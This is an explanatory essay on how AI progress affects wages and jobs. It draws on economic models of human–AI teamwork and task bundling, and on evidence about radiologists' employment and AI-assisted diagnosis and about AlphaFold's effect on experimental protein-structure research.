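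Progress where AI lags can raise or lower labour income. If partial solutions combine, it lowers labour income, because a person could have helped the machine with every problem it learns to solve. If only whole solutions count, people could not solve some of the newly solved problems either. When the machine's tact improves from 0.3 to 0.5, it can solve an extra 18 per cent of problems. People at (0.5, 0.6) could already solve 10 of those 18 percentage points alone, so most of the improvement duplicates what they could do. People at (0.1, 0.6) could solve only 2, and they gain because they can now ask the machine for answers to the other 16. Ide and Talamàs show that progress where AI lags raises labour income under additive communication if AI is far enough ahead of people in its strong dimension.

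These results support the claim about overlap when partial solutions combine but undermine it when they don't. When they combine, greater overlap in abilities comes with lower wages, and progress that leaves overlap unchanged comes with higher wages. When they don't, knowing how fast overlap is growing isn't enough to predict whether wages will rise or fall. In the two rows of the table that cover this case, the share of problems that workers and AI can each solve alone grows by two-thirds. The wage falls by a sixth in the row where that share grows from 15 to 25 per cent, and rises by more than two-fifths in the row where it grows from 3 to 5 per cent.

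The relationship changes once AI overtakes people in both dimensions. Suppose people and AI can combine partial solutions and the machine's accounting score stays at 0.9. The wage of people at (0.5, 0.6) then falls to a minimum of 0.35 when the machine's tact reaches 0.6, at which point overlap is complete. If the machine's tact rises to 0.8, the wage recovers to 0.47, because people can consult a better adviser. A machine that can solve everything would raise the wage to 0.65. An August 2024 version of *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) described labour income first falling and then rising as AI that starts out worse than people at everything gradually improves. That version's abstract stated without qualification that progress in AI's weak dimensions lowers labour income. The 2026 version limits this claim to cases where people and AI can combine partial solutions.

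The recovery may not bring wages back to their peak. If partial solutions combine, the best machine for people at (0.5, 0.6) has perfect accounting and no tact, and it brings the wage to 1.20. This machine is useless alone, so it costs nothing to hire, and each person's tact makes two such machines productive. The advantage disappears if people are weak at everything. At (0.1, 0.2), they would earn 0.40 with that machine and 0.51 with a machine that can solve every problem.

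### Higher output and lower wages

Total output rises with every improvement in AI, including those that lower wages. A better machine can solve everything the old one could, and in this model competition allocates people and machines to maximize output.

The machines' owners receive most of the increase in output. Suppose there are ten machines for each person, and partial solutions combine. When AI moves from (0.9, 0.3) to (0.9, 0.5), output per person rises from 3.44 to 4.88. Machine income rises from 2.70 to 4.50, while the wage of people at (0.5, 0.6) falls from 0.74 to 0.38. Labour's share of output falls from 22 per cent to 8 per cent. In the case where the improvement raises the wage from 0.17 to 0.25, labour's share still falls from 6 per cent to 5 per cent. People who owned some of the machines could gain overall in either case, but in the model workers' only income is wages.

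### How this differs from the task model

In the task model, a firm gives each task to the worker or machine that can do it more cheaply, so improving a machine has no effect if it still costs more than the worker. Suppose a clerk settles disputes at $5 each and a program would cost $10. If a new version brings the program's cost down to $7, the firm still gives every dispute to the clerk, and the clerk's pay doesn't change.

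In the Turing Valley model, a machine attempts whole problems and calls for a person only when it gets stuck. Improving the machine's tact from 0.3 to 0.5 almost halved the wage, even though people remained more tactful, because the machine can reduce the number of useful calls without matching people's tact. Pay could therefore begin to fall well before AI catches up with people in the ability that distinguishes them.

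Ide and Talamàs point out that the two models otherwise agree when partial solutions combine. Progress where AI leads is like making a machine better at tasks it already does, and progress where it lags is like moving tasks from people to machines. With additive communication this comparison no longer holds, because even progress where AI lags can increase the human–machine team's productivity enough to raise wages.

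Which model fits a job better depends on whether someone can tell in advance what each piece of work requires. Entering invoices and settling disputes are easy to separate, so the task model seems suitable for dividing them between the clerk and the program. It's harder to tell which disputes will need unusual tact before somebody has tried to settle them.

### Testing the assumptions

We don't know which kind of communication is more common, and Ide and Talamàs note that studies of human–AI teams typically don't separate the two. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, a person usually accepted or rejected a finished suggestion, which looks closer to additive communication. Freestyle chess players and their engines seem to have combined partial analyses. If AI became better at sharing unfinished work, people at (0.5, 0.6) would gain, because their wage in the table is higher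 when partial solutions combine. But later AI progress would then lower their wage by more, from 0.74 to 0.38 instead of from 0.41 to 0.34.

Faster communication could offset some of the loss. If the improvement in the machine's tact also cut the time per request from 0.5 to 0.25, each person could help twice as many machines, and the wage would fall only from 0.74 to 0.65. The time per request would have to fall to about 0.22 to keep the wage at 0.74.

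The model also holds people's knowledge fixed. If people could raise their own tact from 0.6 to 0.8, their wage would increase by 0.49 before the machine's improvement and by 0.60 after it. So the machine's improvement can lower wages and also make training more worthwhile, provided people can learn faster than the machine improves.

A more serious weakness is that the model assumes the price of a solved problem never falls. Nobody can then earn less than they would without AI, because people can always work alone, which earns 0.30 for those at (0.5, 0.6). But with ten machines per person, output is more than 16 times what people would produce without AI, and customers may not want that much more at the old price. If they spend a fixed total on solved problems, which corresponds to a price elasticity of 1, the wage of 0.38 would buy about 92 per cent less of other goods than the wage of 0.30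 did before AI. The wage of people at (0.1, 0.6), which rises in the table when the machine's tact improves, would instead fall from 0.17 to 0.15 when measured in other goods.

The model needs machines to be plentiful compared with people but scarce compared with the available work. If there were fewer than about one machine for every three people, some people at (0.5, 0.6) would have to work alone, and competition would hold everyone's wage at 0.30. The machines' owners would then collect the entire gain from teamwork. If there were more machines than work for them to do, a spare machine could replace a person without giving up other valuable work. Noah Smith's argument that comparative advantage could keep human wages high depends on a similar kind of scarcity.

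### When workers differ

Everyone in the Turing Valley model has the same knowledge, so AI can't help one worker at another's expense. An earlier model, from *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023), makes the opposite simplification. People differ in knowledge, but knowledge has only one dimension, z, which is the share of problems a person can solve alone.

Before AI, less knowledgeable people become workers, who attempt problems, and more knowledgeable people become solvers, who help when workers get stuck. The best workers team up with the best solvers. Good workers ask for help less often, so one solver can support more of them.

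The model then adds AI with a single level of knowledge. The AI can act as a worker or a solver, and firms can run as many copies as they have computing power for. The table shows wages calculated from the model's equations, assuming that knowledge is evenly spread across people and each request takes half of a solver's time.

| Person's knowledge | Wage before AI | Wage with AI at 0.425 | Wage with AI at 0.85 |
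|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 0.425 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A person whose knowledge exactly matches the AI's always loses, because firms can rent a perfect substitute. The most knowledgeable people gain with either a weaker or a stronger AI, since they can support many cheap AI workers. The least knowledgeable lose from the weaker AI, which competes with them for routine work and draws the best solvers away, but they gain from the stronger AI, because its help costs less than a human solver's did.

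In a 2024 version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs concluded that human-like AI necessarily complements some people and substitutes for others. In their model, each person's wage equals what they add to total output, so a wage rises if AI complements that person and falls if it substitutes for them. In a later version, they also prove that total labour income rises when AI arrives. They report that with the stronger AI, people below about 0.63 or above about 0.95 gain, and those in between lose.

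These cut-offs are a problem for measures of overlap that count how much of a person's work AI can do. An AI at 0.85 can solve every problem that anyone below 0.85 can solve, so by that measure people at 0.2 and 0.8 both overlap with it completely. Yet the person at 0.2 gains and the person at 0.8 loses. The distance between a person's level of knowledge and the AI's predicts the losses better.

Wages also depend on whether AI can work alone. Ide and Talamàs compare AI that can attempt problems itself with AI that can only give advice. If AI can only advise, there is more of it than people need, so the price of advice falls to zero. With advice-only AI at 0.85, the least knowledgeable person's wage is 0.85, twice what they earn when the same AI can also work alone. But total output is lower, and the most knowledgeable people do worse than they would with AI that can take over routine work.

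The economists suggest that this could explain a puzzle in the early evidence on generative AI. In experiments where AI advised people, the least skilled often improved most, yet after ChatGPT's release employers advertised fewer office jobs that required little knowledge. The explanation is plausible, but much of this evidence came before the model, so fitting it is not a strong test. If the explanation is right, experiments with AI advisers will predict wages less well as more AI works alone.

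The gains for the least knowledgeable also depend on there being enough work. In an extension of the model where computing power exceeds the opportunities to use it, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed, while the most knowledgeable keep their jobs by handling problems that AI can't solve. In the main model, the most knowledgeable gain as long as any such problems remain, but lose if AI can solve everything.

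## Radiologists and the bundling of tasks

Ide and Talamàs model work as a stream of problems that somebody either solves or passes on. Most jobs also combine quite different tasks, which one person does for a single salary. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, are the best-known example. AI has matched them in tests at reading some kinds of scan since the late 2010s, yet hospitals are still short of radiologists.

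### Hinton's forecast

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. His prediction about performance was roughly right for some kinds of scan. CheXNet, released in 2017, detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has now approved more than 870 AI tools for radiology, according to Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*. Radiologists use AI to decide which scans to read first, improve image quality and help summarise reports, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

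The advice about training was wrong. American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before. *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs* reports that the number of radiologists has grown by 17 per cent since 2016, that their average pay has risen from about $350,000 to $570,000, and that vacancy rates are near their all-time high. Some of the rise in pay is inflation. A shortage of newly trained doctors alone would have raised pay without much growth in the number of radiologists, so hospitals must also want more of them than before.

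The shortage continued into late 2026. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) summarises a data company's finding that hospitals are buying AI to get through more scans, not to replace the doctors who read them. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, cites a shortage of 600 imaging staff in the San Francisco Bay Area, but these are technologists, who operate the scanners. Their vacancies are weak evidence about Hinton's forecast, because software that reads images doesn't do a technologist's job.

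### Why hospitals still need radiologists

Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI interpreted all the images and nothing else changed, a hospital group with 100 radiologists would still need 64. The other tasks therefore explain why the occupation would not disappear, but they don't explain why it grew. To keep all 100 busy, the group would need about 56 per cent more patients.

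The 36 per cent figure may also be too low for many radiologists today. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many now work from home and hardly ever speak to a patient. The job has also narrowed because more radiologists do no work related to interventional procedures, in which doctors use images to guide treatment inside the body. Their share rose from a third in 2008 to half in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026).

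AI also reads scans less well in hospitals than in tests. Most tools look for one condition in one type of image, and about 60 per cent of tools cover stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer. Accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that didn't supply the training data. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Even a correct tool can add work. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because somebody has to check which of its findings are real.

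An earlier example is the software that American clinics bought around 2000 to find breast cancer on mammograms. It had done well in trials, and from 2001 the government's Medicare programme paid radiologists $7 extra to use it. But researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven with the software did 20 per cent more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. The software was much cruder than today's AI, so this is better evidence about the unreliability of trials than about what AI can now do.

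The law would keep radiologists at work even if the software were perfect. The FDA treats most tools as assistants, so a doctor must read the scan and sign the report. A tool that works alone must meet a much higher standard, including proof that it will reject any image it can't handle. Malpractice insurers often cover only diagnoses that a doctor has reviewed, and one sells a policy with a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". The MedScout report found that reimbursement rules determine which imaging tools become widely used.

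Finally, doctors order more scans when scans get faster. Hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, and at Vancouver General radiologists' productivity rose by 27 per cent for X-rays and 98 per cent for CT scans within a year. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60 per cent. Scanners were improving at the same time, so digital images don't explain all of the increase. Of the four explanations, only this one accounts for the growth in the number of radiologists as well as the survival of their jobs.

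All four explanations applied to the same doctors at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, argues that radiology is a poor guide to other occupations because the law forbids patients to use AI in place of a radiologist. This is a strong objection. If hospitals may not replace radiologists with AI, the survival of radiologists can't show that overlap in tasks is harmless or that a varied job protects the worker.

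The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has a different reason to doubt that radiologists' other tasks explain why AI hasn't replaced them. In a comment that Willison (2025) reposted, he observes that nobody seems to have identified a task at which radiologists beat AI. He suspects people can't list everything a job involves, especially someone else's. One experiment did find that radiologists had something the AI lacked.

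### Radiologists with AI predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) paid 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from real patients. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the image, and sometimes they also saw the AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged the diagnoses against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these diseases have no definitive test.

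The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Its algorithm dates from 2019, so for chest X-rays Hinton's forecast about accuracy came true on time. Yet seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, because confident predictions improved their accuracy and uncertain ones reduced it. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, did help them.

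Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose the probability of a disease is 50 per cent before anyone looks at the X-ray, and a shadow raises the radiologist's estimate to 75 per cent. If the AI also reports 75 per cent because of the same shadow, the right answer is still about 75 per cent. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice multiplies odds of three to one by three to one and gets nine to one, or 90 per cent.

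If radiologists had only underweighted the AI, they would still have gained some benefit from it, but double counting can make a diagnosis worse than it would have been without help. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people respond to AI recommendations, also found that people underweighted the AI. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, however, people usually did better with AI than without it, though on average still worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

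AI assistance added nothing in the X-ray experiment. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should instead go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. Radiologists would then read fewer scans, even though they know things the AI doesn't.

Evidence from hospitals is more favourable to AI assistance. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at one health system as it introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Over 117,063 scans, the radiologists agreed with 97 per cent of the AI's negative results and 84 per cent of its positive ones. They rejected 30 per cent of the clots it reported in the first year and 12 per cent in the second. They may have learned that it was usually right, or they may have begun checking less carefully.

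The number of these scans rose by 16 per cent, while the number each radiologist read in a month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4. Death rates among patients hardly changed. If the two scan figures cover the same period, about 40 per cent fewer radiologists were reading such scans each month. That doesn't necessarily mean anyone lost work, because ten scans a month is a small part of the job and the hospitals may have assigned lung clot scans to fewer specialists. The researchers have not yet separated the effect of the AI from other changes at the hospitals.

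### When the quality of tasks multiplies

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) offers a theory of why automating one task need not make a worker less valuable. It builds on a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this kind of model, the value of the output depends on the quality of each task multiplied together, so poor work on one task lowers the value of the work on the others.

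Imagine a radiologist with one hour to read a scan and advise the surgeon about it. The quality of each task equals the fraction of the hour spent on it. If the radiologist divides the hour evenly, output is:

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Now a machine reads the scan with a quality of 0.6. The radiologist can give the whole hour to the surgeon, which raises the quality of the advice to 1:

0.6 × 1 = 0.6

Output more than doubles, although the machine reads only slightly better than the radiologist did. Most of the gain comes from the radiologist's extra attention to the other task, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. Even a machine that reads worse than the radiologist can raise output. With a machine of quality 0.3, output would rise from 0.25 to 0.3.

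More generally, if a job has n equally important tasks and a machine takes over k of them, output rises as long as:

θ > q × ((n − k) / n)^((n − k) / k)

Here θ is the machine's quality and q is the quality the worker used to achieve on each task. With two tasks, the machine has to be more than half as good as the worker was.

A standard exposure measure would rate this radiologist's job as 50 per cent exposed, because AI can do one of its two tasks. It would give the same rating to a job whose two tasks were independent. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures which average exposure over tasks will overstate displacement when the tasks depend on each other. The effect on workers also depends on which tasks are exposed and whether the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks.

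The size of the gain depends on the generous assumption that doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality. If quality is instead the square root of the time spent, each extra minute helps less, and the radiologist working alone produces 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5. Output with the machine is still 0.6, so the gain is 20 per cent instead of 140 per cent. A machine with a quality of 0.3 would now reduce output.

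Higher output per radiologist doesn't determine how many radiologists a hospital will employ, either. If radiologists use the time saved to handle more patients, jobs depend on how many more scans doctors order, just as weavers' jobs depended on how much more cloth people bought. If they use it to give the same patients better advice, the hospital may need as many radiologists as before. The theory therefore gives a clearer prediction about pay than about the number of jobs.

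### When a job is hard to split

The radiologist in this example could hand the scan to AI and keep doing the rest of the job. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) ask what happens if separating the tasks is costly. In their model, a job has two tasks, and AI can either help a person with one of them or do it alone while the person does the other.

When a job is cheap to split (a "weak bundle"), AI takes over the task it can do and the human job shrinks. Workers then lose out if lower prices don't bring in enough new customers. When a job is expensive to split (a "strong bundle"), AI makes the worker better at it, and the worker still sells the whole service and keeps more of what customers pay.

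In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano describes what makes a job hard to split between AI and a person. Customers' needs may be so hard to predict that a firm can't tell which requests to send to the AI. Doing one task may also make a person better at another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient. And banks, courts and patients want a person they can hold responsible, but it can be hard to establish who was at fault when AI writes a report, a person signs it and it turns out to be wrong.

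The chest X-ray experiment supports the point that one task can help with another, since clinical history made the radiologists more accurate. But that history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which hospitals find hard to supply for training AI, mainly for practical and privacy reasons. If hospitals solve that problem, this part of the bundle could be separated from the rest even if the AI gets no better at reasoning.

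Travel agents show how a job can split. Online booking took over searching and ticketing, and the number of agents in the United States is now more than 60 per cent below its peak during the dot-com boom. Those who remained moved into planning expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025. Some of that rise may have occurred simply because the lowest-paid agents left.

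It's easy to call ticket booking a weak bundle in hindsight. To make a forecast, someone would have to measure, before the machine arrives, how much would be lost by splitting a job. Otherwise, any job that survives can be called a strong bundle. Ecologists had a similar problem when any difference between two coexisting species could count as a difference in niche. According to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano acknowledged in a July 2026 talk that there is a lack of good research on which bundles will survive.

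### Winners and losers in the same occupation

Radiologists' average pay could rise even if some radiologists earned less. A doctor who reads scans well but explains them poorly has more to lose from image-reading AI than a colleague with the opposite strengths. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, estimate how much such differences matter across the US economy.

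In their model, workers differ in how good they are at each task, and an occupation gives each task a weight according to the time it takes. Take an occupation with four tasks that have weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. When AI takes over the first, workers spread their time over the others in the same proportions, so the weights become 0.5, 0.125 and 0.375. The effect of this shift on a worker's pay, measured in logarithms, is:

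weight of the automated task × (average skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task)

If a worker's skill is 0.5 higher at the automated task than at the others, the shift changes log pay by 0.2 × −0.5, or −0.1, which is a pay cut of about 10 per cent. A colleague in the same occupation, with the same exposure, gains about 10 per cent if their skill is 0.5 lower at the automated task than at the others. Changes in productivity and prices then raise or lower pay for everyone in the occupation.

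Freund and Mann sorted about 19,000 task descriptions into 38 groups and asked a language model to write time diaries for each occupation. They inferred people's skills from the jobs and wages of Americans in a long-running survey. Then they calculated what would happen if language models automated part of each group of tasks, in line with a published exposure measure.

Moderate exposure to AI raises pay on average, because workers can concentrate on what they do best. High exposure lowers it, because AI takes over the tasks that drew people to the occupation. But Freund and Mann find that the effects vary widely within occupations, and that the people with the largest gains and losses are those who stay in highly exposed ones. Many of those who lose stay because their pay would also fall in the jobs they would most likely move to. Social skills become more valuable and analytical skills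 less so, and low earners gain slightly more than high earners.

These are projections, and nobody has yet checked them against what AI did to the same people's pay. The model assumes workers' skills never change and everyone has a job, so it can't show unemployment or the benefits of retraining. It also assumes AI is only just good enough for firms to use, which leaves out most of the savings from much better AI. The finding that equally exposed workers can fare very differently is more secure than the estimated size of any gain or loss, because it follows whenever colleagues have different strengths and the mix of tasks changes.

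### Redesigning the job

Under all these theories, workers are protected only while some of the job still needs a person. In the example with one hour and two tasks, a machine that could only read scans produced nothing without the radiologist, so the radiologist was worth the entire output. The table, which ignores the machine's cost, shows what happens if the same machine learns to advise surgeons equally well.

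| Machine's quality at each task | Output of radiologist and machine | Output of machine alone | What the radiologist adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

At a quality of 0.9, the value the radiologist adds falls from 0.90 to 0.09 when the machine learns the second task. Before that, every improvement in the machine's reading made the radiologist more valuable.

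Employers also have the most reason to automate the last task. Imas imagines a firm that can automate a task for $10 million. If 19 other tasks still need a person, the firm keeps paying the worker, but if this is the only task left, it saves the whole salary. He therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants, although consultants score higher on exposure. A reader replied that workers in jobs with many tasks might become increasingly valuable until the job suddenly disappeared. Gans and Goldfarb's model partly supports this. Automating one task changes the return from automating the next, so firms may adopt several machines at once even if AI has improved smoothly.

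A hospital can change what a radiologist's job includes before AI can do the whole job. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, considers a hospital where AI begins to read images. The hospital could combine advising doctors and checking the AI in one broad role, or give each task to a different specialist. Radiologists' pay could then depend on a skill that hardly mattered before, while skill at reading images might count for little. In his talk, Garicano called this kind of unbundling the real threat to workers. If splitting jobs gets cheaper, workers keep only part of their old job, which more people can do, and pay falls.

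Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the chest X-ray experiment, propose dividing the work between radiologists and AI instead of having AI assist radiologists. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, goes further, saying that AI could replace a great many radiologists now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this, and describes hospital leaders as saying that only regulation prevents it.

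*Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, published by Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists, quotes another hospital chief, David Lubarsky, as saying that AI correctly reads 99.97 per cent of essentially negative scans in low-risk patients. A program that called every scan negative would score 100 per cent on that measure, so the figure doesn't show how many sick patients the AI would miss. A hospital would need to know that before letting AI read such scans alone.

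Even a strong bundle of tasks may protect only the most senior workers. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that a firm can keep its most expert job intact while eliminating a less expert one that used to include the automated task. In a teaching hospital, the eliminated job might be that of the trainee who first reads a scan before a senior radiologist signs the report. The record number of residency places in 2025 suggests that hospitals had not begun to cut trainee posts.

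## AlphaFold and structural biologists

AI that reads chest X-rays does a task that radiologists also do, using the same images. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, the order of the amino acids in the chain that folds up to form it. No person can make that prediction, and structural biologists instead find the shapes of proteins by experiment.

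The claim about overlap therefore leads to two conflicting forecasts. AlphaFold and structural biologists have very different abilities, which suggests that AlphaFold should complement them, but both produce protein structures, which suggests that it should replace them. Some patent-based measures of overlap try to separate tasks from outputs. People who want developers to build AI with abilities humans lack assume that abilities matter more than outputs.

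### Two ways to find a shape

Biologists can read a protein's sequence cheaply from DNA, and public databases contain hundreds of millions of sequences. AlphaFold compares a sequence with related ones from many organisms. If two amino acids tend to change together, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein. Enough such pairs narrow down the possible shapes.

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) describes a sudden improvement in predictions of protein structure. Up to 2016, the winners of a regular contest to predict structures that experimenters had found but not yet published rarely averaged more than 40 points out of 100. AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020, and the judges had long treated 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures for free in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later.

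The most common experimental method for finding a protein's shape is X-ray crystallography. Biologists purify the protein, grow it into a crystal, fire X-rays at it and work out its shape from the pattern of scattered rays. In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), they freeze many copies of the protein in a thin film of ice and combine hundreds of thousands of images into a three-dimensional map. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) estimates that one structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 to $300,000. Even a US programme designed for speed found structures for fewer than 3 per cent of the proteins it selected.

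### Experiments after 2021

Biologists deposit the structures they find in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The table combines wwPDB's *Statistics For PDB Structures That Are Deposited And Processed By Year* with the 2025 total from RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*.

| Year | Structures deposited |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 10,957 |
| 2018 | 12,179 |
| 2019 | 13,377 |
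| 2020 | 15,436 |
| 2021 | 14,573 |
| 2022 | 16,344 |
| 2023 | 17,064 |
| 2024 | 19,322 |
| 2025 | 20,974 |

Deposits to the Protein Data Bank (PDB) grew by 36 per cent in the five years after 2020, compared with 41 per cent in the five years before. Research on Covid-19 probably inflated the 2020 figure, so the slowdown may not be real. AlphaFold also wasn't the only influence on the later growth. wwPDB's *20,000 Structures Deposited to the PDB in 2025* (2025) credits cryo-EM and faster crystallography as well as AI.

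Raw totals of deposited structures exaggerate the amount of research, because a team sometimes deposits hundreds of nearly identical structures on one day. Hill and Stein removed these duplicates, along with structures from the Covid-19 virus, and examined deposits from 2017 to early 2024. The rate of deposits after AlphaFold's release in July 2021 was about the same as before, or slightly higher. More than 60 per cent of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so biologists weren't just finishing old projects.

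Hill and Stein found that biologists shifted only slightly toward proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, although comparative advantage might have led them to concentrate there. AlphaFold gives each prediction a confidence score, and the average score of the proteins biologists were studying fell by one point after the release, while the scores had a standard deviation of more than ten. But Hill and Stein cite a study by Qian that found biologists moving away from the best-predicted proteins within narrow classes, so AlphaFold may have replaced some experiments.

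These figures are good evidence against rapid displacement, but they don't show how many experiments there would have been without AlphaFold, because the whole field got access at once. Hill and Stein also warn that scientists, many of whom have permanent jobs, may keep doing the experiments they trained for even if the results have become less useful. But leading journals still publish these experiments at about the same rate, which suggests that other scientists still value them.

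### Did AlphaFold's users do more experiments?

In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) of the Innovation Growth Lab used citations to identify structural biologists whose work built on AlphaFold, and compared them with others who had similar earlier records. Those who built on AlphaFold deposited 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures. Their structures were less similar to known ones but showed less fine detail.

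As Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge, matching can't rule out that the most productive researchers were the first to take up AlphaFold. They also found that researchers who cited AlphaFold only as background had increases in publications and citations similar to those of researchers who used it in their methods. This makes that explanation more likely, because if AlphaFold had caused most of the increase, we would expect the researchers who used it to gain more. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's *AI in Science* project page, Google DeepMind supported the study, but the lab kept control of the analysis.

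Researchers who choose to use AlphaFold may differ from those who don't, so Mohnen and Gans compared about 530,000 proteins instead of researchers. AlphaFold's predictions are confident along the whole length of some proteins and along almost none of others. After its release, deposits of structures for proteins with fully confident predictions rose by 41 per cent relative to proteins with no confident prediction. Deposits of further structures for proteins that biologists had already solved rose by 64 per cent, while deposits of first structures for unsolved proteins did not rise. Well-predicted proteins tend to have many known relatives and might have attracted more research anyway, so Mohnen and Gans allowed for different trends among proteins with different histories.

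A relative rise of 41 per cent doesn't necessarily mean 41 per cent more experiments, because laboratories may have moved from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones. Such a move should have raised the average confidence score that Hill and Stein tracked, but the score fell slightly. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain.

Researchers also disagree about whether AlphaFold has led biologists to study more unfamiliar proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026, *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*) found that the share of structures from new groups of proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, and stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. Mohnen and Gans found that well-predicted proteins yielded fewer such structures. Sun and colleagues compared the field with its own past, so another change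 around 2021 could explain their result. They found the shift mainly in papers that cite AlphaFold, but this may not show that AlphaFold caused it, because biologists who study unfamiliar proteins have the most reason to use it.

### Predictions as a starting point

AlphaFold helps with crystallography experiments by predicting protein structures that biologists can use to estimate information the detectors don't record. Detectors record the strength of each scattered X-ray but not its phase, meaning where the wave is in its cycle, and biologists need both to reconstruct the protein's shape. They usually estimate the phases from the known structure of a similar protein, a method called molecular replacement, and then correct the result against their own data. Before 2021, this method required somebody to have solved a similar protein by experiment.

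An AlphaFold prediction can replace that earlier structure. Hill and Stein report that among crystallography projects on proteins that resemble no solved protein, use of the shortcut rose by 21 percentage points from just under half. By early 2024, AlphaFold was the starting point for more than half of the structures that used the shortcut and had no close relative in the archive. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases where AlphaFold predictions worked after every starting structure from the archive had failed.

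Biologists can also fit predicted structures into cryo-EM maps. Sun and colleagues found that 38.7 per cent of cryo-EM structures deposited in 2024 came with papers citing AlphaFold2, compared with 20.2 per cent of crystallography structures.

In these projects, AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape, and the biologist uses experiments to find where the prediction is wrong. They combine partial solutions, as in the version of Ide and Talamàs's model where AI progress can either raise or lower pay. AlphaFold still substitutes for some human skill, because a biologist who was good at working out difficult phases now has less of an advantage.

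### What a prediction leaves out

Even confident AlphaFold predictions can be wrong. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared predictions with experimental data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*. The most confident predictions had about twice the errors of high-quality experimental structures, and about 10 per cent of them had errors large enough to make the affected parts unusable for drug discovery, according to Berkeley Lab.

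Many structural biologists seem to share this caution. The AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project's *What Was AlphaFold?*, a blog post critical of AI, quotes a survey from another version of Hill and Stein's paper. Asked whether they trusted predictions enough to skip experiments, 29 per cent of structural biologists said never, 42 per cent said usually not, and 6 per cent said always or most of the time.

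AlphaFold2 also usually predicts only one default shape for a protein, but proteins change shape as they function or when another molecule binds to them. An experiment can show the protein with a particular drug attached, or at a particular acidity. So the outputs of AlphaFold2 and experiments overlap less than it seems when we call both "a protein structure".

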